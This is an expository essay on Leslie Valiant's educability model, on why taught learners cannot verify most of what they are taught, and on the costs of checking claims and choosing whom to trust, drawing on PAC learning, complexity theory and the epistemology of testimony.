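# Why teachable learners cannot verify most of what they are taught

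## Educability and the missing power to check

Educability is a model of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out in his 2024 book, *The Importance of Being Educable*. Valiant, a Harvard professor who won the 2010 Turing Award, uses the word for the combined capacity to learn from experience, to be taught by explicit instruction, and to chain together and apply knowledge gained in either way. He proposes that this capacity let humans build civilizations when no other species did, and that machine designers should aim for it too. He prefers the term to "intelligence", which he complains has no agreed definition.

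Instruction here means taking in an explicitly stated rule, theory or report from someone else without having the experience behind it. Anyone who can learn this way soon holds far more beliefs than they could test. The verification gap is the difference between what a learner accepts from instruction and what it could verify itself. Valiant thinks that any educable learner, whether a person or a machine, has this gap, and that some of it will never close.

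### The three parts of the model

A cat owner has seen many bouquets and can recognise a lily, though nobody ever defined one for her. Her vet mentions once that lilies poison cats. She has never seen a poisoned cat, but she remembers the rule. Months later, a guest brings flowers, and she notices lilies among them and puts the vase out on the balcony. She learned to recognise lilies from experience and learned the rule from instruction, and she combined the two when she moved the vase.

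Valiant (2024), in *The Parameters of Educability*, calls these the three pillars of the model and holds that no two of them are enough to describe what is special about humans. Other animals have some of these abilities. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in April 2024, Valiant granted that an ape can sometimes repeat a complicated task after a demonstration, which comes close to following instructions. He proposes that humans differ by integrating all three. Each pillar also has a mathematical counterpart, and these differ considerably in what they guarantee.

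The counterpart for learning from experience is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). *Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant* illustrates it with a learner who has to work out what a mammal is from a random sample of animals, each labeled "mammal" or "not a mammal". The sample will most likely contain no platypus or echidna, so the learner may settle on a rule such as "hairy, warm-blooded, suckles its young, bears live young". That rule is approximately correct because it fails only for the two egg-layers. But there is a tiny chance that every mammal in the sample is a platypus or an echidna, and the learner would then wrongly conclude that mammals in general lay eggs. No method can exclude such an unlucky sample, so the most a learner can ask for is a rule that is *probably* approximately correct.

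In symbols, let D be the probability distribution from which both the sample and all future cases come, and let the error of a learned rule h be the chance that h misclassifies a new case from D. A PAC learner must be able to reach, for any small ε and δ that one cares to name,

$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{error}_D(h) \le \varepsilon\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, this means that at least 99% of samples lead to a rule that gets at most 5% of new cases wrong. Learning counts as efficient only if the number of examples and the computing time grow at most polynomially (no faster than some fixed power) as ε and δ shrink and the cases get larger. The learner doesn't need to know anything about D in advance. If nearly all the mammals it met were platypuses, "lays eggs" would be a good enough rule for its purposes.

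Valiant told Carroll that PAC learning gives good assurance over many cases but very weak assurance about any single case. The reviewer of the earlier book objects that it fits naturally only where someone supplies labelled examples of a category with an exact or nearly exact definition. Where those conditions hold, though, the learner has a stated reason to trust what it has learned.

The counterpart for instruction is the universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 design for a single machine that can carry out the program of any other. An educable learner can likewise absorb a formula, a recipe or a list of steps and apply it to particular situations. This guarantees that the learner will follow the instructions properly but not that the instructions are good, since a universal machine runs a faulty program exactly as it runs a sound one.

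Valiant calls his formal system for chaining Robust Logic. It works on a "Mind's Eye", roughly a working memory that holds a few objects and the relations between them, which it updates one rule at a time. Rules learned from examples are only approximately right, so their errors can add up. If two rules each fail in at most 10% of situations, at least one of them fails in at most 20%, so a conclusion that needs both holds in at least 80%. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, uses the same percentages to illustrate the guarantee, assuming the mix of situations stays reasonably stable.

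### Why instruction is the exposed part

The 10% in that calculation comes from examples. The cat owner learned to recognize lilies from years of seeing bouquets and being corrected, but she learned the rule about poison from one remark by one vet. If the rule fails at some rate q, her chained conclusion holds at least 90% minus q of the time, and she cannot estimate q from her own experience. The PAC guarantee doesn't cover the rule, because learning in Valiant's 1984 paper means acquiring knowledge "in the absence of explicit programming", and being given a rule is close to explicit programming. If the vet was mistaken, she is also unlikely to find out later, because obeying the rule keeps the cat away from lilies and so prevents the harmless encounter that would reveal the mistake.

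Educability includes the ability to absorb instruction, but Valiant writes that "nowhere in the definition" is there a matching ability to verify it. He calls this lack a fundamental vulnerability of any educable entity. People can absorb information just as readily whether or not it is true. They can follow a film equally well whether it is fact or fantasy, he remarked to Carroll, and they can apply a theory of physics or politics the minute after hearing it.

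Learners may also not use what they are taught until decades later. Joshua Rothman discusses this delay in *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, a *New Yorker* essay on Valiant's book. He gives the example of someone who learns CPR years before coming across a drowning man. Valiant counts this ability to use a lesson long afterward among the strengths of the human mind. When the lesson is wrong, though, the delay is a disadvantage, because nothing happens in those years that could contradict it.

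Learning from examples also carries some risk because, as Valiant points out, a learner has to decide which of the examples it meets are genuine. But one fake among a thousand real examples will usually do little damage, whereas a learner can pick up an entire false theory from a single sentence.

His first example is a student in a lecture course on quantum mechanics, who has little opportunity to repeat the experiments behind the theory. His second is a citizen who hears about an event that happened that day on the other side of the world and has little opportunity to travel there and look. "We either believe it or we don't believe it," he says of such news on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 541*.

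Valiant (2024), in *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?*, a short interview for Harvard's news site, observes that people have neither the time nor the need to repeat the experiences of others, including difficult scientific experiments. Teaching is useful because it lets them skip this repetition. A physics student who insisted on verifying each result before accepting it would be learning from experience, at the pace of the original discoverers, and would probably not get through the first term. So a good part of the gap between what students are taught and what they can check comes from the same thing that makes teaching useful, and it does harm when the teacher is wrong or dishonest.

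### Verifying a belief and choosing one

A learner in this position can respond in two ways, which Valiant calls belief verification and belief choice. Belief verification means testing the content of a belief against evidence from the world. The learner can compare the belief with examples it remembers, or combine it with other beliefs and see whether the result contradicts a remembered case. It can also look for new examples or set up an experiment to produce an especially informative one. Belief choice means deciding whether to accept a belief based on its source or its fit with existing beliefs, without testing its content directly.

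A physics student who accepts an equation because the lecturer wrote it on the board has made a belief choice. If she spends an afternoon in the laboratory and measures an interference pattern that the equation predicts, she has verified a small part of what she was told. A citizen who believes foreign news because he trusts the newspaper is also making a belief choice, as is his neighbour who rejects it because it conflicts with her view of the country. Small children make belief choices too when two adults give them different names for an unfamiliar object.

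Belief choice and verification can be hard to tell apart. Judging whether a claim fits existing beliefs is part of belief choice, and noticing that it conflicts with a remembered example is part of verification, but a person may not know which she is doing. Much of what she "remembers" about the world also came from other people. If a new claim agrees with those secondhand memories, it agrees with earlier teaching, which is some evidence for it, though weaker than agreement with an observation.

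Any learner that runs on its own and lets outside information change its behaviour must have some policy of belief choice. Valiant remarked in 2024 that AI systems mostly escaped this problem because human trainers picked their material. Belief choice governs what the learner lets in, but it does not shrink the verification gap defined above. A learner with excellent judgement about teachers could still be unable to verify almost any of what they had taught it.

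### What the thesis claims

Valiant runs together three claims that differ in strength, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The mildest claim is that checking resources are limited, as the student and the citizen both illustrate. Probably no one would deny this. If it were the only claim, the gap could narrow a great deal as instruments get cheaper, travel gets faster, or learners pool their resources.

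Valiant also makes a stronger claim, that the gap is "fundamentally difficult to overcome" and not merely an oversight of human evolution. If that is right, even an engineer starting afresh could not repair the model by adding a checking module. The argument for this claim is thinner than one might expect. Valiant introduces it with "We believe", and the examples of the student and the citizen do not establish it, since they lack time and the means to travel. In his own field, calling a problem hard usually means having a proof, or a conjecture that has survived long scrutiny, that no efficient method solves it in general. He told Carroll that cryptography depends on functions that are hard to learn in this sense. He offers no comparable result for checking taught theories, so "fundamentally difficult" remains an informed judgement.

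His last claim is that part of the gap cannot be closed. His example is a report of something that happened centuries ago, about which certainty may be impossible however much effort one makes. One good example is enough to support the claim, but it doesn't show how large that part of the gap is, which could be anything from a small fraction to most of what anyone believes.

In conversation he has gone further. Eight months before the paper, he told Carroll that people are very bad at evaluating the theories others give them because the task is inherently difficult, and added, "I think there's no way it can be done." Read literally, this would make belief verification impossible, yet the paper lists methods for it. Earlier in the same answer, he had allowed that people may relate a new theory to their previous knowledge. His example was a political theory, where the hearer wants to know whether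 it will be good for her, and his pessimism is easier to understand for a question that broad. The paper's wording, "some of the gap", is a better guide to his position.

### Trust, evolution and the standing of the argument

Humans readily believe what they are told, even though they have poor means of checking it. In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, a summary of the book for general readers, Valiant suggests that this readiness to trust developed in a world that was neutral towards our learning. When early humans learned to find food, warmth and shelter, nothing in their surroundings was trying to mislead them about what food or shelter was, so believing their senses served them well. Today many people try to influence what others believe, with old-fashioned propaganda or with deepfakes.

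The suggestion explains trust in the senses better than trust in speech. Finding food belongs to the first pillar, but the vulnerable pillar is the second, where information comes from other people, who have always had interests of their own. And although an evolved habit of trust might explain why people check less than they could, it would not show that checking is hard. Valiant also distinguishes these two points. He says the weakness is more than a freak by-product of evolution because descriptions of events remote in space or time are difficult for anyone to verify.

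All of this is a conceptual argument about a model, and Valiant reports no experiment for it. "I'm not doing experiments on humans," he told Carroll. He argues instead that a computational model earns confidence when small changes to its definition leave it essentially the same, as happened with Turing's. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) quotes a reply in which Valiant adds that a modeler must also say which phenomenon in the world the model is meant to match, which for educability is the extra cognitive capabilities of humans.

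The power to check is missing from Valiant's definition of educability, but it does not follow that people lack it or that no one could add it. Valiant treats belief choice and belief verification as "parameters" of the model, settings that evolution, schooling or an engineer has to supply, much as a computer's builder decides how much memory to install. He does not have a checking procedure with the kind of clear specification and guarantee that PAC learning gives for learning from examples. His May 2026 paper restates the three pillars and proposes a way to make chaining more reliable, but it still contains no method for testing a taught rule.

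Learners may be a little better protected against false teaching than Valiant suggests, because learning from experience is one of the three pillars of his model. A learner who follows a taught recipe and gets a flat cake has evidence against the recipe. How much protection this gives depends on what was taught. In his review of *The Importance of Being Educable*, Walter Cummins complains that the three pillars suit problems with tangible results, such as a crow stripping a twig to dig out insects or engineers building a rocket, but badly suit a course on Plato's *Republic*. A student can absorb Plato's theory of the ideal state, but she cannot build one to test it. Cummins argues that political, theological and philosophical systems have no definitive practical outlet, so someone can apply one all her life without getting clear evidence against it.

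## What it takes to check a taught claim oneself

Even a claim with tangible results takes work to check. A hiker who hears from a friend that moss grows on the north side of trees can test the claim with any of Valiant's four methods of belief verification, since trees and compasses are easy to find.

### Valiant's four methods

Comparing the rule with remembered cases takes only seconds. If the hiker clearly recalls a trunk with moss all the way round, she knows that the rule has exceptions. More likely she recalls nothing so useful, because she had no reason to notice which way the moss faced on the thousands of trees she has walked past. The few trunks she does remember are probably the oddest ones. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1983) complains that philosophers have almost universally idealised memory in their models of belief. A person with an ideal memory would find every relevant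 case as soon as she heard a new claim, but a real person may have seen a counterexample and not think of it. Failing to recall one is therefore only weak evidence for the rule.

Even when she doesn't directly remember a case, she can test the rule by combining it with her other beliefs. She believes the north side of the oaks near her house faces the river. If her friend is right, the moss should be on the river side, but she remembers scraping it off the side facing the road. One of her beliefs must be wrong, but it could be the rule, her sense of direction or her memory of the oaks. If she finds no contradiction, she has learned only that the rule fits what she already thinks, and a false rule can fit too.

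Checking new trees with a compass takes the learner an afternoon. This is better than relying on memory because she can choose the trees before she knows whether they fit the rule, and can record the failures as well as the successes. She can then estimate how often the rule fails, at least for the kinds of trees in the woods she visits.

She may still not know why the rule works. Perhaps moss grows wherever a trunk is damp and shaded, and north sides happen to be shadier where she lives. In an ordinary wood the two explanations predict nearly the same thing, so she could look at hundreds of trees and not know which is right. To test them, she could put up posts in an open field and screen the south faces of half of them from the sun. Moss on the screened faces would count against her friend's rule. She can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen cases than from hundreds of ordinary ones,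 but she has to think of the rival explanation first and then wait years for the moss. Some experiments also do harm. The cat owner could quickly find out whether lilies poison cats, but she would have to put her own cat at risk.

### How many cases it takes

For a rule that applies to many cases, one can work out how much looking is enough. Let r be the share of trees for which the friend's rule is wrong. If the hiker picks trees at random and independently of one another, each one agrees with the rule with probability 1 − r. Suppose she wants to rule out an error rate of e or more. If r is at least e, the chance that all n of her trees agree with the rule anyway is

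$$(1-r)^n \le (1-e)^n$$

She wants this chance to be small, say at most δ. Solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{e}$$

When δ is 0.05, which statisticians call 95% confidence, the top of the last fraction is almost exactly 3. So she needs to check roughly 3/e trees, and all of them must agree with the rule. The exact numbers are below, with the time needed at one minute per tree.

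| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no failures | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | about 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 50 hours |

A few checks can protect a learner against badly wrong rules, since a rule that fails half the time will almost always fail within the first five trees. Rules that rarely fail take many more checks, because ruling out an error rate one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many cases. Raising the confidence level adds fewer checks. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 checks at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

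The quantities e and δ play the same role here as ε and δ in Valiant's model of learning from examples, but checking a given rule takes fewer cases than finding one. If the hiker had to pick the right rule out of a million candidates, the standard bound for PAC learning would require about 1,700 examples for the same 1% error rate and 95% confidence. Her friend therefore saves her some work by telling her the rule, even if she checks everything he told her.

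If she finds one tree among hundreds with moss on its south side, the rule doesn't always hold, but it might still be right more than 99% of the time and therefore useful. If she allows for one such failure, she needs to check 473 trees rather than 299 to rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence.

The 95% means that a rule with an error rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 checks at most 5% of the time. It is not the chance that a rule is good after passing, which also depends on what share of the rules the learner hears are bad. Suppose that every rule she hears is either perfect or wrong in exactly 1% of cases. A rule that passes all 299 checks then has about a 5% chance of being bad if half the rules she hears are bad, and about a 31% chance if nine in ten are.

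Checking a whole theory takes more work than checking a single rule, and Valiant worries most about theories. If a theory consists of 100 rules, all of them bad, and a student checks each one 299 times, about five will pass every check. To be 95% confident of not accepting any bad rule, she would need to see each rule pass 757 checks, or 75,700 in all, unless a single case can test several rules at once.

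All these numbers assume that the cases are chosen at random, which they seldom are. The hiker will look at trees near the path, and 299 trees on one slope share the same soil, wind and sunlight, so she may learn little more from them than from one tree. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, describes the same problem in testing computer programs. A tester can try a program on a sample of inputs, but the sample has to represent the inputs that people will care about, and those depend on human goals that nobody can list in advance. He quotes the computer scientist Richard Karp, who asked how anyone could know "what the population of problem instances is going to be". Learners have this problem too, because when they are taught a rule, they often can't tell where they will use it.

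### A time budget

Checking every taught claim could take more time than a student has. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she is taught 20 new claims a day and could check each in an hour. Checking a year's claims would take 7,300 hours, but with eight hours' sleep a night she is awake for only 5,840. If she spent one hour a day checking, she could check 365 of the 7,300 claims, or 5%.

An hour per claim is probably too long for some claims and too short for others. A learner can confirm in seconds that the library closes at six by looking at the door. Checking how often a drug causes a side effect would take her far longer than an hour, even if she had patients to observe. At an average of ten minutes per claim, the total falls to about 1,200 hours a year, which is possible in principle but requires more than three hours of checking every day. This estimate supports only Valiant's mildest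 claim, that resources for checking are limited.

### Checking a belief against all the others

Searching thoroughly for contradictions is also a lot of work, for mathematical reasons, even though it can be done by thought alone.

The simplest way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table. The table has one row for each combination of true and false among the basic propositions, and the beliefs are consistent if all of them are true in at least one row. Each additional independent proposition doubles the number of rows, so two propositions need four rows and ten need 1,024.

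Cherniak calculates how soon a truth table becomes too large to check. He imagines an ideal computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. If it ran for the whole history of the universe, which he puts at 20 billion years, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. The table for 138 independent propositions has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Today's estimate for the age of the universe is closer to 13.8 billion years, but using it lowers the limit by only one proposition. Elsewhere in the article, Cherniak guesses that a person's factual and commonsense knowledge has around 100,000 entries.

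Truth tables are a clumsy way to check whether beliefs are consistent, but the theory of NP-completeness suggests that no method will be fast in every case. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in polynomial time. If someone gives the learner a row that makes all her beliefs true, she can quickly check that it does. Finding such a row, or showing that there is none, may take much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that checking consistency is the same problem as SAT, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, mainly because decades of attempts have failed to find one, but nobody has proved it.

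A contradiction can also be easy for a person to see but take a standard method very long to find. Suppose a hotel manager believes that the hotel has ten rooms and that eleven guests each have a room to themselves. Anyone can see that this is impossible. But the manager's beliefs can also be written out as separate statements about which guest is in which room. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, a technique behind many automated theorem provers, then needs a proof whose length grows at least exponentially with the number of guests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other systems of logic have much shorter proofs of the same fact. The difficulty therefore depends partly on the system used, though researchers generally expect every practical system to have hard cases of its own.

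Everyday theories are usually harder to check, since they contain words such as "every" and "some". Logic that includes these words is called first-order logic. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one first-order statement follows from others, so no algorithm can always determine whether a first-order theory is consistent, however long it runs.

These results come closer than anything Valiant offers to proving that verification is fundamentally difficult. But they cover only one of his four methods, and only when it is carried out perfectly. A learner who managed this would still know only that her beliefs could all be true together.

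### Why people get by with inconsistent beliefs

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Many taught rules have the form "if this and this, then that", with a single conclusion and no "or". Logicians call these Horn clauses, and there are fast methods for checking whether a set of them is consistent. A learner can start from the facts she knows, add whatever the rules allow her to conclude, and stop when nothing new follows. Any conflict among the beliefs will have come up by then. Cherniak also mentions the mathematician Stephen Smale's proof that the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving certain optimisation problems, runs slowly only on inputs that are in a sense rare.

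It is harder to say whether an actual person's beliefs are an easy case, because someone would have to describe a typical belief set, which raises Karp's question again. People do manage to reason, which suggests that they don't attempt the full problem.

People can reason without fully consistent beliefs. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so one pair of conflicting beliefs would license a person to conclude anything, but nobody reasons this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes formal logics in which a reasoner can start from inconsistent premises and still reach sensible conclusions. Cherniak thinks that people get a similar benefit from keeping their beliefs in compartments, which stops an error in one place from spreading everywhere.

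Valiant's Robust Logic is also built for a learner whose beliefs don't fit together perfectly. The abstract of *Robust logics*, his paper on the system, describes statements that are approximately consistent with each other and with the world, and claims polynomial bounds on the computation needed for both learning and deduction. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) describes the system's notion of truth as weaker than classical entailment, which requires a conclusion to be true in every situation where the premises are. A rule in Valiant's system has to hold in most of the situations the learner meets. The hiker can believe that moss grows on the north side of trees and also that it grows all round trees in ravines. Taken strictly, these beliefs contradict each other as soon as she finds a mossy tree in a ravine. But if she rarely walks in ravines, they can both be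 accurate enough to use.

Tolerating conflict between beliefs is a good answer to the worry that searching for contradictions would paralyse a learner. It is less helpful for checking what others have taught her, because she learns less from each conflict. If two rules clash, she can no longer conclude that one is false, since she may just have found an exception. Keeping beliefs in compartments has a similar drawback, because she may never notice that two of them conflict.

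### Tests that rest on taught beliefs

When a test does produce a clear failure, the learner still has to work out what failed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the apparatus and on other parts of physics. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to beliefs in general, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. If a hypothesis predicts an observation only together with certain background beliefs, then failing to observe it shows that the hypothesis or at least one of those beliefs is false, but not which.

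For a learner who gets most of her beliefs from others, the background is mostly taught as well. Take the physics student who goes to the laboratory to measure an interference pattern. She shines a laser through two narrow slits onto a screen and measures the distance between the bright bands. According to her textbook, this distance is

$$s = \frac{\lambda L}{d}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L the distance to the screen and d the distance between the slits. The label on the laser gives a wavelength of 650 nanometres, the label on the slits gives a separation of 0.1 millimetres, and the screen is 2 metres away. The bands should be 13 millimetres apart, but she measures 15. The formula may be wrong. But the slits may also be only 0.087 millimetres apart, which would give the same result, or the laser's label or her ruler may be inaccurate. She took the two labels and the markings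 on the ruler on trust, just as she did the formula.

She will almost certainly blame the equipment, and she has good reason to. Suppose she starts out 99.9% sure of the formula and 95% sure of each of the two labels and the ruler. Suppose also that these are independent, and that an error in any of them would throw off the measurement. After one bad result, the probability that the formula is wrong is

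$$\frac{0.001}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.95^3} \approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%. The trouble is that her 99.9% also came from her teachers. A student who had learned a false formula and trusted it just as firmly would blame the slits too, and would go on believing the formula.

She can do better by repeating the test with other equipment. If five separate set-ups all disagree with the formula, and their faults are independent, the same assumptions give a probability of about 94% that the formula is wrong. Tests are therefore still useful under the Duhem-Quine thesis, but they take more work and equipment. The source of the equipment also matters, since five lasers from the same faulty batch would be no better than one. Professional physicists divide this work among many people, as in the many-author paper that the philosopher John Hardwig discusses.

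Background beliefs can also make a false claim pass. If the student's ruler is off by the right amount, a bad formula will look correct. Sometimes the check relies on something more doubtful than the claim itself. In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but he needed methods that go beyond it. Cherniak repeats a story in which someone asked another logician, Alfred Tarski, whether the proof made him feel more secure about mathematics. Tarski answered, "Yes, by an epsilon", meaning by a vanishingly small amount.

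### Whether teaching people to check would be enough

One could object that Valiant's model isn't missing anything, because a person can learn from a teacher how to check claims. An educable learner can absorb any explicit procedure, including "pick 299 trees at random and count the failures". Schools teach pupils to run controlled experiments and to look for counterexamples. Valiant lists teaching to reason among the parameters of educability.

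Educable learners can acquire the skill of checking claims, as the objection says, and those who learn it well get more out of the same effort. A trained checker counts the trees that break the rule as well as those that fit it, and she notices that damp shade might explain the moss. She may then replace a long survey with one good experiment. She also knows when five cases are enough and when she needs 3,000, so she doesn't waste time on precision a claim doesn't need.

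But most of the difficulties remain after she has learned all this. The mathematics of random sampling requires 299 cases for an expert as much as for a novice. A better method can use fewer cases only by drawing on other knowledge, such as a theory of what moss needs to grow, and that knowledge usually came from instruction too. Training also doesn't take her to the other side of the world to check the news, give her another 16 hours in the day, or make the hard cases of consistency checking easy.

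Software development gives some idea of how much training helps people check their work, because programmers learn to test their programs and have strong reasons to do it. Reviewing studies from the 1970s and 1980s, Cherniak reports that testing took up most of the cost of a typical software project. Even when programmers tested properly, about one error per 100 statements remained, and their corrections were more likely to contain errors than the original code was. Tools have improved since then, but even those programmers could run their programs as often as they liked, and few students can test a theory of history or economics in a comparable way.

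Learners may also be taught how to check claims, and a teacher can pass on a bad procedure as well as a good one. A believer in astrology might teach a learner to test her horoscope by looking each evening for an event that matches it. The learner will nearly always find one, and each match will make her more confident in the horoscope.

She can get around this by testing the procedure itself. If she secretly swaps her horoscope for one written for another sign and finds a match just as often, she learns that almost anything would pass the evening check. More generally, she can try a method of checking on claims she already knows from her own experience to be true or false, and see whether it distinguishes them. This uses the first pillar of Valiant's model. But it works only for subjects in which she has enough experience, and she tends to depend least on teachers in those subjects.

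A skilled learner with an hour a day for checking would therefore still leave most claims unchecked. She could use the hour better by checking claims that are likely to be false or would do serious damage if they were. But she would have to judge which claims are suspicious before testing any of them, and that takes belief choice.

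## Choosing whom to believe instead of checking what they say

Choosing whom to believe saves a learner work because one judgement about a teacher can cover everything that teacher says. If the student who hears 7,300 new claims a year hears them from ten teachers, she could pick 59 claims at random from each teacher and check only those. If all 59 prove true, she can rule out that the teacher's error rate is 5% or more, with the same 95% confidence as before. At an hour per claim, this takes 590 hours a year instead of 7,300. The saving grows with the amount taught, since 59 checks would also be enough for a teacher who made 100,000 claims.

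Few students sample their teachers' claims like this. They rely on something easier to check, such as whether a university hired the lecturer, and Valiant notes that education at every level depends on trust in teachers. A learner who misjudges a teacher may acquire thousands of false beliefs, rather than the one she would get from misjudging a single claim. Even if she judges a teacher correctly, she only knows how reliable he is on average. If 5% of the 7,300 claims she is taught in a year are false, she acquires 365 false beliefs without knowing which ones they are.

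### Where choosing ends and checking begins

Belief choice is hardest to tell from verification when a learner rejects a claim because it contradicts what she already believes.

One way to separate them is to ask whether the evidence is independent of the teacher. Roughly, would it have looked any different if the teacher had been wrong? Let T mean that the teacher asserts a claim H, and let E be the evidence. Then E supports H beyond the teacher's own word only if

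$$P(E \mid T, H) > P(E \mid T, \neg H)$$

where ¬H means that H is false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between authorities, uses this condition to decide when a second expert's agreement adds anything to the first expert's opinion.

Suppose a student finds that chapter 9 of her history textbook agrees with chapter 2. An author with a mistaken theory would probably have applied it in both chapters, so the agreement is very weak evidence that either chapter is right. She would learn more from a contradiction, because at least one of the chapters would have to be wrong.

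It is harder to classify a learner's decision to reject a museum guide's claim because it clashes with her textbook. If the guide and the textbook's author worked from different records, the textbook gives her some evidence against the guide. But she has only the author's word that the textbook is right, so she has checked the guide secondhand, by choosing to believe the author. If the guide and the author had instead agreed because both relied on the same old handbook, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence.

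Laboratory work can also fail this test. If the physics student's lecturer had labelled her laser and slits with numbers chosen to make his formula come out right, her measurement would have agreed with the formula whether or not it was true.

The difference between choosing whom to believe and checking what they say is therefore one of degree, and it depends on which teacher is being checked. Very few of a person's beliefs rest on evidence independent of all her teachers.

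### The regress of vouching

A learner who can't judge a teacher herself can ask someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a learner who asks Bill whether Alice tells the truth. She then needs a reason to trust Bill, so she asks Carly about him, and then she needs a reason to trust Carly. Critics of reductionism, the view that hearers need reasons of their own for trusting what others tell them, use this regress as an objection.

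If the learner has followed Carly's directions a dozen times and always arrived, the chain of references ends in direct checks. If only Alice vouches for Carly, the chain is circular, and three swindlers could vouch for one another as easily as three honest people. Otherwise, the learner stops asking at some point and trusts the last person in the chain without evidence that this person is reliable.

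Direct checks are the best of these ways to end a chain of trust, but they are less useful for judging people further along it. Someone who gives good directions may be a poor judge of character. Suppose the learner has a 90% chance of being right about Carly, Carly has the same chance of being right about Bill, and Bill has the same chance of being right about Alice. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%.

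John Hardwig, the philosopher who discusses the many-author physics paper, thinks a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, though he allows that she can gain knowledge this way. Goldman disagrees that it must be blind. He says a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons for a claim but may have other reasons to think the expert's reasons are good.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

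Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to settle the question. A homeowner is in this position if one engineer tells her that a crack in her wall means the foundations are sinking, and another says it is only drying plaster. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Most of what the engineers say about soil and loads is esoteric to the homeowner. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence she might still use, all of which have weaknesses.

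If she listens to the engineers argue, she may notice, without following the details, that one has an answer to every objection and the other has none. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, suggests watching for people who keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can still see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

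But Anderson grants that if the denier had replied that two of those animals were reptiles, the reply would have had the right form, although it is false. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating. Listening to arguments will therefore expose clumsy frauds more often than practised ones.

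The homeowner can also count how many other engineers agree with each side. Goldman warns that this count can mislead, using the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so by the condition above, more followers add no more evidence. Someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time also adds no evidence if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. An engineer who inspects the wall herself can provide evidence. If she would confirm a true diagnosis 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, her agreement multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is true by four.

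So the homeowner needs to know how the others reached their opinions, and Levy thinks this takes expertise too. Scientists depend on one another constantly and for good reasons, and only someone who knows a field well can tell when they defer too much. Dissenters exploit this by calling a consensus groupthink.

Credentials are easier to look up. Anderson ranks the people who testify about a scientific question, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and leaders in the field, and gives far more weight to those near the top. But a degree is other experts vouching for its holder, which brings back the regress. Levy adds that in long-running disputes both sides have credentials. Those who spread doubt about climate science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and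 Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. That is a serious problem for credentials in fields where the experts are mostly guessing, but it is hard to see how it could apply to astronomers who predict eclipses.

The engineer who found sinking foundations may also own a firm that repairs them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A financial interest is a good reason to discount what someone says, but the engineer may still be right about this wall. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, because an outsider would then have trouble finding anyone in the field who could point it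 out. Levy notes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of having financial motives too, because many of those scientists live on grants. He doesn't think the two cases are equal, but he doubts that a novice could tell.

Goldman has most hope for track records. Novices can use them because some statements are esoteric at first, meaning that only experts can judge them, and become exoteric later, when anyone can. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If many of a person's predictions like this come true, novices can infer that she knows something they don't, even if they have no idea how she does it. The same applies to someone who repairs a car or cures a patient. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers,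 as there were for the engineers who worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Once novices have tested a few experts in this way, those experts can vouch for their students and colleagues, so trust in these people is also ultimately based on direct checks.

Novices seldom have such a record, however. Goldman admits that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. Levy points out that experts may also disagree about what counts as success. Judging the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, takes more than counting the deaths they prevented, because they also did economic and psychological harm that might have affected people's health. Experts still couldn't agree on how the 2008 recession had affected mortality.

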